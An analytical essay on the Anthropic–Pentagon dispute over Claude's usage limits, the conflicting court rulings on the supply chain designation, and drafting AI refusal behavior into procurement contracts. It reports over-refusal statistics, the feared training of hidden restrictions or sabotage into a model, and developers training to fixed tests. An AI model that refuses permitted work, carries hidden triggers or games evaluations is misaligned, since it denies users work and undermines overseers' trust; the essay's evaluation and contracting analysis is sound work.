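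Developers worry about misuse that they can't see or can't stop in time. According to Biddle, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A written ban is of limited use to a company that may never learn of a violation.

Running the filters helps with this, but a filter can check only what passes through the system. Although it can detect a request to rank targets, it can't reliably determine whether a spreadsheet of phone locations belongs to foreign soldiers or to Americans whose data an agency bought, or how someone later uses the answer. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers could supply some of that context. But Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", so an engineer who objects to a lawful operation can advise against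 it but apparently can't stop it.

The department also tries to avoid dependence by having many suppliers. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the May announcement presented the eight agreements partly as a way to avoid being locked in to one vendor. DW describes Reflection as a maker of open-source AI, and if the Pentagon runs such a model on its own machines, it can change the filters or retrain the model without asking anyone. Altman told employees he expected a rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If OpenAI's classifier blocks a planner's request, the planner may soon be able to send it to another company's model on the same network.

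## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused the terms the Pentagon wanted, and the resulting dispute is the closest there has been to a test of who can change an AI system's limits after a contract is signed. The Pentagon never got the change and instead used powers outside the contract to exclude the company. Two courts have reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

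### A proposed modification

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In contract terms, the department was making an offer, and accepting it for work already under way would have meant a bilateral modification.

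Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. Michael later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits at a December 4 meeting, but only if the department called in real time to request each one. He described this as a demand for an approval role in military decisions. A commander would understandably dislike having to make such a call, but the court saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

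On January 9, during these talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" terms within 180 days. The memo applied to the department's own staff, so its negotiators had to obtain those terms, but signed agreements did not change.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. Declining a proposed modification does not breach a contract, so the existing terms stayed in force.

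### Why the department did not order a change

The court's detailed chronology doesn't mention a change order, and one probably could not have worked. Anthropic's own agreement with the department was a prototype agreement, a type that includes a changes clause only if the parties write one, and neither side has published such a clause.

The military also used Claude Gov through partner companies, and a change order to a partner wouldn't have bound Anthropic. Michael's memo on the dispute refers to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

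A change order was also unsuitable because it alters the work a contractor performs, while the two limits restricted what the customer could do with the model. Removing them would have required Anthropic to give up a right under its license, and a standard changes clause doesn't let a contracting officer order that.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. This power lies outside the contract and can force a company to do business with the government, which no changes clause can do.

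The threat might not have worked against Anthropic. The government could probably have required the company to keep supplying the Claude it already sold. Requiring a Claude without usage limits would have been harder, because the Commerce Department's rules under the act have long let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a customer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were among those terms. The department could have answered that the rule protects ordinary commercial terms, such as price and payment, and not a supplier's views on warfare.

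No court had to choose between these arguments because the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday, the legal site Lawfare reported. The threat later hurt the government in the California case, where Judge Rita Lin pointed out that using the act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security. That is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger to national security three days later.

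### The February 27 posts and the formal designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

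None of these actions modified a contract. In his post, the president told his own agencies what to use, and some of them complied by using ordinary contract tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, sent Anthropic stop-work orders, which pause work under a contract. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had no statutory basis, as the government later conceded in court.

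Hegseth also announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. He did so in a social media post, which couldn't extend the company's agreements or add to what they already required. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. The threat was never tested, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

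The formal designation followed on March 3, under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted in 2010, lets the department exclude a supplier from purchases for its national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology more generally. Both statutes allow the government to exclude a company from subcontracts as well as direct contracts, but neither entitled the department to an altered version of Claude. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

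It is unclear whether the department also terminated its contracts with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit wrote in an April 8 order that the department had canceled them. In California, the government argued in later briefs that Anthropic's federal contracts hadn't been terminated yet, and Judge Lin attributed this to a March 26 preliminary injunction that had restored the previous situation. Neither court identified a termination clause that the department had used.

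Negotiations continued. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Whether Anthropic could alter or disable a deployed model

The department said it feared sabotage. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines. The court called this memo the government's entire rationale. In a declaration of March 17, Michael called such interference reasonably likely. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of model updates. By the summer, the government was telling the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

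Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, to support its claim that it can't see into or control a deployed model. They explained that the model is static, so Anthropic can't patch Claude the way a company patches ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and outside cloud providers then test the new model with prompts that imitate its intended uses before they approve it.

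The government offered no evidence to contradict this. Its record didn't describe any technical route for a backdoor. The government had begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for tampering, but it never claimed that the audit had found any.

The remaining risk was that Anthropic could in theory train a hidden restriction into a new version of Claude, and the department's tests might miss it because nobody can fully inspect a large language model. Judge Lin was unconvinced, because the department decides when to deploy a new version and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, which left only its argument that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

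The D.C. Circuit gave the point about updates more weight. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, quotes the court as saying the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". To get better models, the department has to accept new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

The evidence seems to rule out a remote shutdown of the models on the department's systems. An analyst could still first encounter a refusal that Anthropic openly trained into a model when they need the model's help, because tests can only sample what people will ask. Any model with trained refusals carries that risk, including models from companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

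### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the increased risk was partly due to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits, by contrast, had been in place for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

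The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Judge Lin rejected this, partly because the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter the model. If Anthropic might do that whatever its contract allowed, signing the "all lawful uses" term wouldn't have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign couldn't fully explain the designation.

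Courts usually give the government more latitude over a contractor's speech when the government acts as a customer, for example by ending a contract. Judge Lin held that this lenient test didn't apply, because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies were exercises of "sovereign power, not contractual power". Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too, since the measures went far beyond any risk the government had identified.

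The designation also did not meet the requirements of Section 3252 itself. That section concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, which Judge Lin read as covering covert acts, not an openly stated position on contract terms. The department also broke its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered less intrusive measures. The designation also violated due process because Anthropic got no chance to respond beforehand.

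The ruling left the department free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts lawfully. But Judge Lin also held that several agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, had acted illegally when they ordered staff to stop using Anthropic's products, because they were carrying out the president's retaliatory order. An agency can't drop Claude to punish the company for speaking out, though it can presumably still do so because it wants a model with fewer restrictions.

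### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Under the 2018 act, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to contest its second designation in that court. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, they were reluctant to make the government keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" but acknowledged that the case raised novel and difficult questions.

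On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, relied on the wording of Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a developer that openly trains its model to refuse a task can be a supply chain risk. The court accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

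The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The department had sent its supporting materials on March 19 and considered Anthropic's response before confirming the designation on June 3, so the majority found that any earlier mistake had caused no harm.

Judge Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggest deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In Judge Henderson's view, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

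CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in the case, argues that the majority turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The dissent reads the list of verbs more naturally. But the majority also has a fair textual point, since Congress used "an adversary" and "subvert" in the earlier law and chose the broader "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018.

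### How the rulings fit together

| Issue | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Does open refusal of a contract term count as a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, if the developer can restrict what the product does |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
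| Was notice after the event enough? | No | Yes |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that the department considered any | The department could choose a clean break |
| Result | Designation, boycott and government-wide ban struck down | Designation upheld |

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts' findings on motive are much harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day after the same negotiation. They may differ partly because Judge Lin assessed the designation together with the two social media posts, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

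For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The government-wide ban and the boycott have no legal force, so civilian agencies may use Claude and defense contractors may use it in work for other customers. Some contractors may be more cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

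The government's conduct has not always matched its legal position. Judge Lin cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit docket showed the case still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal of the March injunction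 in California until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the courts left open about the contract

Neither court decided who may change an AI system's safety behavior under a signed contract, and neither interpreted a changes clause or the terms of the 2025 agreement.

Both courts treated the new term as requiring Anthropic's consent. The D.C. Circuit's free-speech ruling depends on this. The court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for its "refusal to assent to a contract term". The department wouldn't have needed that assent if it could have imposed the term on its own.

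The September ruling still weakens a developer's position in negotiations. A company that declines a modification already risks losing the contract, and if it sells to the military, it now also risks losing its subcontracts on the department's work. A contractor can at least challenge a termination by proving bad faith, but under the majority's reading of the 2018 act, a company can be a supply chain risk even if its intentions are good.

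### The case for government control

Unlike a software company, elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for how the country fights. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force. If each supplier adds its own limits, the military must follow rules that voters can't change and that a company's next chief executive might rewrite.

Somebody also has to interpret those rules, possibly in minutes, and people can disagree about how much human involvement a particular strike needs to avoid being "lethal autonomous warfare." The department had a recent example of how such concerns could arise. According to media reports in the D.C. Circuit's record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, and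 Judge Lin noted that nobody had identified any attempt to stop the use. But a commander planning the next operation could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to it.

Trained refusals make this worse, because they can stop the work without anyone at the company deciding to stop it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make operations fail. Declining to renew Anthropic's own contract wouldn't have removed Claude from other contractors' software. The majority thought the president and the defense secretary should weigh the risks of leaving Claude in place against the risks of removing it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

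### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

The department accepted Anthropic's two limits at the start, worked under them for two years and then asked for different terms. So Anthropic didn't impose new limits on a customer that already depended on it. A right to refuse new terms gives a company little protection if the government can treat the refusal as a security threat. Other companies will notice and may agree to terms they consider unsafe.

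A developer may also know things about its product that the customer doesn't. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't questioning the department's expertise in running operations. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can refuse to certify a plane for a certain maneuver without claiming command of the air force. On surveillance, "lawful" may be too weak a standard, because the law was written before anyone could cheaply combine scattered data about millions of people.

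If Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can simply choose not to buy it. Anthropic's lawyer made this argument to the judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Punishing a company for limits it has disclosed could even make the military less safe, by giving developers a reason to say less about what their models refuse.

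Anthropic never disputed that the department could stop using Claude. The government's argument is a much stronger reason not to rely on Claude in combat than to stop a contractor from using it to draft training manuals for the department. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted the broader exclusion because examining each contractor's uses would have brought "delay, expense, and uncertainty".

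## Writing safety behavior into a contract

Anthropic's two limits applied to the customer, so testing Claude could not have shown whether a new version still met them. An agency that cares about a particular refusal can ask for a more precise term, preferably before it awards the contract, while other bidders are still competing.

### Turning a refusal into a test

If a contract requires only that a system be "safe and reliable," the parties can disagree about what it must refuse. A testable requirement lists kinds of requests and the right response to each. In the running case, the model should decline to compile a profile of a named private person, but it should sort or summarize case files, including files with medical information. The contract then limits both wrongful compliance (answering a request the model should decline) and wrongful refusal (declining one it should answer).

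The contract needs to limit both wrongful refusals and compliance with harmful requests, because a model can trivially meet either limit alone by refusing everything or nothing. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in matched sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the biological target was. They also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse and tried each five times per model. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but only one of the 75 attempts at the harmful ones. Kimi K2.6 refused all 75, along with 91.5% of the harmless prompts. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), earlier research on 32 systems found a correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and its rate of wrongful refusal. But a model can refuse most dangerous prompts without refusing many harmless ones. Grok 4.20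 refused 3% of the harmless prompts and 81.7% of the prompts in the most dangerous of the three tiers.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as a refusal. Half of the 18 leading models in the study sometimes gave hedged, partial help with the most dangerous targets, which a yes-or-no count misses. The test should also use the agency's own system instructions, because rewording the instructions changed refusal rates by 27 to 87 percentage points in the three non-Anthropic models the researchers tested.

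The agency has to write the requests and review the answers. The contractor loses the flexibility that a vague promise would allow, and may fail a test by chance.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a voluntary template for public buyers, takes a similar approach. The supplier must test the system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". But the annex for accuracy levels is blank apart from an instruction to describe them, so the buyer still has to choose the numbers. The blog post *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* argues that the official commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice.

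### How many requests a test needs

Suppose the parties accept a wrongful refusal rate of 2% on ordinary file requests and consider 5% unacceptable. They want at most a 5% chance of failing a system whose true rate is 2%, and about a 10% chance of passing one whose true rate is 5%. A standard approximation gives the number of requests:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.282 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 289

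The figures 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the bell curve that match the 5% and 10% error rates. The table gives the results for round numbers of requests.

| Requests | System fails if it refuses | Chance that a 2% system fails | Chance that a 5% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 5% | 44% |
| 300 | 11 or more | 4% | 11% |
| 500 | 16 or more | 5% | 2% |

In a test of 100 requests, a system that refuses far too often would pass almost half the time. Using 300 requests instead would add only $600 in review costs, assuming a reviewer earns $90 an hour and needs two minutes per answer.

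The requests have to be independent of one another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reworded most of the test questions six ways but counted each question once in the statistics, because a model tends to answer all six versions alike. If an agency wrote 50 requests and reworded each six ways, it would have 300 prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between rewordings, those prompts would provide only as much information as about 86 independent requests, which is 300 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5).

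Wrongful compliance usually needs a stricter limit. If a system correctly declines all 299 requests in a test, its true error rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Several models in the RefusalBench study declined all 75 attempts at the harmful prompts, but that result is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%. Allowing no errors is hard on the contractor, however, because a system that wrongly complies once in 1,000 requests would fail a 300-request test about a quarter of the time. The parties could allow one error, but they would then need 473 requests to support the same claim.

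An agency comparing two versions needs far fewer requests if it sends the same ones to both. With separate requests for each version, it would need about 640 per version to tell a 2% refusal rate from a 5% one with the same error rates. Suppose instead that both versions get the same 300 requests, and the new version refuses everything the old one did plus another 3% of requests. About nine answers would change, all in the same direction. Five such changes with none in the other direction would be strong evidence of a real difference, and the agency would see at least five about 95% of the time.

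Weidener and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 this way. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 attempts where Opus 4.6 had answered, and the reverse happened once. The refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Both models refused every prompt in the most dangerous tier, so the stricter behavior brought no gain there. If an agency's contract had identified the model only as "Claude Opus", an ordinary upgrade could have brought a change this large.

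### Why one fixed test isn't enough

A passing score describes behavior only on requests like those in the test. Reusing the same 300 requests every year would also let a developer train for them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) suggests rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret, but expects this only to reduce the problem. GSA's March draft offered some protection because it treated the government's tests as government data, which contractors couldn't use for training.

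*RADE* (2026), a paper on running AI systems safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, such as from an answer to a refusal. If an update removes ten refusals from the 300 requests and adds ten others, the refusal rate stays the same, but drift is 6.7%, and reviewers know which 20 requests to read. The measure can't detect when an update makes an answer worse without changing the type of outcome.

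The contract should also limit refusals for each type of case file, because an overall limit can hide a problem with one type. Suppose the test has 60 requests for each of five types. A system that refuses one medical file in six and nothing else would make about ten refusals, which is within the overall limit. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similarly uneven results in a small manual trial of Claude models on programming tasks. Database and login functions held steady from one version to the next, while tasks involving structured data often broke.

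A model's settings can also affect its safety behavior. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave worse answers as the share of harmful advice grew. Kaplan caused this drift on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause it. But an agency that might turn off reasoning to save money should test the model with reasoning on and off.

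### Naming the version and who may change each layer

A contract that names a dated version of the model prevents an argument over whether a new release is still the same product. The name has to be specific because a general one can cover many releases. Abraham and Bucknall report that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. All nine developers they examined offered more specific version names, so asking for one is reasonable. Under such a contract, the developer has to keep an old model running, and the agency has to wait for improvements until it has tested them.

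In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how models from several companies chose startups to invest in, and returned to the models a year later. Of the four models from the first round, two had been retired and one could no longer be accessed the same way. The fourth kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The developers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the developer had missed its own deadline. An agency that signs for a year should therefore put a minimum notice period in the contract instead of relying on the developer's website.

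Even a fixed version can behave differently if the developer changes how it runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model set to low effort reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in none of the later runs under the same name and setting.

The contract should therefore list who may change the weights, the system instructions, the filters and the default settings, and require a log of changes to each. This prevents a dispute in which the refusals have changed even though everyone agrees that the model is the same. The list should include the cloud provider. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. The agency has to log its own edits too. Developers may dislike keeping a log that reveals how their filters work.

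Both Facchini and Abraham and Bucknall want changes to the system to trigger new tests. That's sensible, but it depends on somebody reporting the change, so a small monthly test is worth adding. The contract must also permit testing, since six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. (GSA's AI clause already gives agencies a right to test.)

### Approvals and urgent fixes

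Disputes over informal orders can lead to constructive change claims. To prevent them, the contract can name one person on each side who may approve changes to the listed behavior. For the government, this should be the contracting officer. A technical official can still choose among settings that don't affect that behavior. The drawback is that investigators may wait weeks for a signature on a change that takes ten minutes to make.

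Urgent fixes need a separate rule, because a developer that discovers an attack can't wait for a contracting officer. But "safety" is broad enough that a developer could use it to justify any new refusal. The contract can limit urgent fixes to cases of serious and immediate harm, require prompt notice and set an expiry date. It can also specify that urgent fixes may only add refusals, not remove them. Under these terms, the agency accepts that the system may stop answering some requests without warning, and the developer has to defend each fix within days.

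The European Commission's clauses also let the supplier act first. A supplier that has reason to think the system no longer conforms to the contract must correct the problem immediately and inform the buyer. The clauses define a "substantial modification" as a change that the supplier's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. For such a change, the supplier must assess the system again, and the buyer may audit it. No clause requires the buyer's approval first. A supplier could also describe its planned changes very broadly in the original assessment, so that few later ones would count as substantial.

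### Precedence and price

The required behavior belongs in the schedule of supplies or services, where it outranks the license and usage policy. The contract should attach the usage policy as of a particular date, so that later updates can't change the contract's terms. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that ties its policy to a model version, so without a dated copy, a policy change applies to every customer at once. The developer then has to track which version applies to each customer, and the agency doesn't automatically benefit if the policy becomes looser.

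Contractors may object to the high rank. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that GSA's clause, which has the same rank, can impose duties that a contractor cannot fulfill. It wanted GSA to limit the override to data protection. An agency could answer a similar objection by giving top rank only to the listed behavior and leaving the rest of the vendor's terms unchanged.

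A price list prevents later arguments about what a change should cost. For instance, the contractor might offer to change one filter category for $30,000, including a new test. The agency could also buy an option, which would let the contracting officer order that change without further agreement from the contractor. This fits the rule that commercial contracts change only by written agreement, because the contractor agreed to the option at award. But the contractor will charge for the risk, and the agency may pay for an option it never uses. A separate quote is more realistic for retraining, which is too unpredictable for a fixed price.

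Under the European Commission's clauses, the buyer pays for any outside auditor. The buyer also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for helping with the audit, unless the audit finds a violation.

### Binding the developer and planning the exit

None of these terms helps much if a reseller signs them and the developer doesn't. Before award, the agency can ask for a written commitment from the developer that covers only what the developer alone can do. This keeps the reseller from being held responsible for things it can't control, but it may reduce competition by shutting out small resellers.

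The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted contractors to owe only commercially reasonable efforts, with no liability if the developer refused to cooperate. That's fair to the reseller but leaves the agency without a promise from anyone about what the model will refuse. GSA's final clause makes a similar compromise for retired models. If an outside developer controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor, according to Zava. Open-weight models may have no developer to negotiate with, and PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duty to pass GSA's terms on to developers of these models unworkable. Where no developer can be held to the terms, whoever runs the model has to promise the safety behavior.

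Trope notes that federal contracts require a supplier to keep working while a claim is pending, but commercial contracts seldom do. A reseller could therefore have to continue serving the agency during a dispute while the developer is free to stop. The developer's commitment should include an interim-use term that keeps the last approved version running during a dispute, with its refusals unchanged. Under this term, the developer may have to support a use it objects to for some months, and the agency may have to accept a refusal it wants removed.

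Exit terms deal with a similar problem at the end of the contract. The agency needs time to test a replacement, and the developer wants to know when its obligations stop. The agency should keep its test requests and results so it can hold the next supplier to the same standard. If it paid for a fine-tuned model, the contract should also settle who keeps it. Under GSA's March draft, the government would have owned the model, but the contractor would normally have had to delete its own copies at the end, so an agency that hadn't asked for a copy in time could have lost the model.

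### A sample clause

The author wrote this clause as an illustration and invented the numbers. It assumes that the benefits agency buys a hosted model from a reseller under a commercial contract.

1. The system declines requests to compile a profile of a named private person ("profile requests"). It answers requests to sort or summarize case files ("file requests").
2. The agency tests the system with 300 requests of each kind, at least half of them new, through the service its investigators use. The system fails if it complies with any profile request, refuses more than 10 file requests, or refuses more than 5 of the 60 about any one type of file. An answer that leaves out a substantial part of what the user asked for counts as a refusal.
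3. The contractor supplies the model version named in the schedule. It gives 90 days' notice before retiring that version and provides the replacement alongside it for the last 30 days. A replacement enters service only after it passes the test.
4. The developer may change the weights, filters and default settings, and the agency may change its own system instructions. Each keeps a log. Neither may make a change that causes the system to fail the test.
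5. Only the contracting officer and the contractor, both signing, may change paragraphs 1 and 2.
6. The contractor may immediately block requests that create a serious and immediate risk of harm. It notifies the contracting officer within 24 hours. After 14 days it must remove the block, obtain the contracting officer's signature, or let the agency leave with a refund of unused fees.
7. This clause is part of the schedule of services and prevails over the attached usage policy. Later versions of the policy apply only if both parties sign them.
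8. Changing one filter category costs $30,000, including a new test. The contractor quotes separately for retraining.
9. Before award, the contractor provides the developer's signed commitment to paragraphs 3, 4, 6 and 10.
10. During a dispute, and for up to 90 days after the contract ends, the agency may keep using the last approved version at the contract price.

When the head of the fraud unit emails to ask for profiles, the contractor forwards the message to the contracting officer and changes nothing. If the officer agrees with the request, she proposes a modification to paragraph 1, which the contractor may decline. If the contractor accepts and a filter causes the model's refusal, the price is $30,000. If the model learned the refusal in training, the officer has to decide whether the quote for retraining is worth paying. The same modification should amend the attached usage policy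 if that policy forbids profiling, because otherwise the agency would not be permitted to use the profiles the model writes.

Suppose the developer releases a new version that complies with four of the 300 profile requests. That version fails, so the old one stays in service. Another new version declines all the profile requests and refuses only nine file requests, but all nine concern medical files. It also fails, though it would have passed if only the total number of refusals counted.

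Later, someone steals an investigator's password and uses the system to find the addresses of domestic violence victims. The developer blocks all requests for addresses that evening and notifies the contracting officer the next morning. Investigators lose a function they need, but the agency changes its passwords within a week and the developer lifts the block.

The clause wouldn't catch an investigator who asked for ten harmless-looking summaries about the same person and assembled the profile by hand. A test of single requests can't detect that, so the agency would also need to review how its staff use the system.

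### Government control, developer control or joint consent

The sample clause requires joint consent for the listed behavior. The parties could instead let one side decide.

Under government control, the contracting officer can order a refusal added or removed. GSA's March draft came close to this by banning discretionary refusals. Democratic accountability is one argument for this arrangement, and speed is another. But the people a refusal protects aren't parties to the contract. In the running case, the agency that wants the profiles would also decide whether to keep the safeguard against them. A supporter could reply that privacy law, inspectors general and courts exist to prevent abuse. That reply is persuasive when the change is public, but much less so when it is classified.

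Under developer control, the company decides what its model refuses, as OpenAI says it does for the filters in its Pentagon agreement. The developer knows its model best and sees attacks on all its customers, but the agency may lose a function it paid for. The jump in refusals of harmless requests between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shows how large that loss can be. A contract can reduce this risk by letting the developer choose its methods while holding it to agreed error rates, with a refund if it misses them. The European Commission's clauses take roughly this approach, without the refund. The approach works less well for an agency that can't easily switch to another product.

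If changes require joint consent, either side can block them. The system can keep refusing requests it should accept because the contractor won't change it, or a useful safeguard can be delayed because the agency won't sign. Default rules reduce these problems by keeping the last approved version in service, letting urgent fixes take effect at once, and making the cost of leaving clear to both sides. They do little about unequal bargaining power, since the stronger side can still get a signature by threatening to leave.

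Joint consent is probably the benefits agency's best choice for the few refusals that matter to both sides. The developer can control everything else, as long as the system passes the test. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs an internal rule on who may approve a change more than it needs a supplier's signature.
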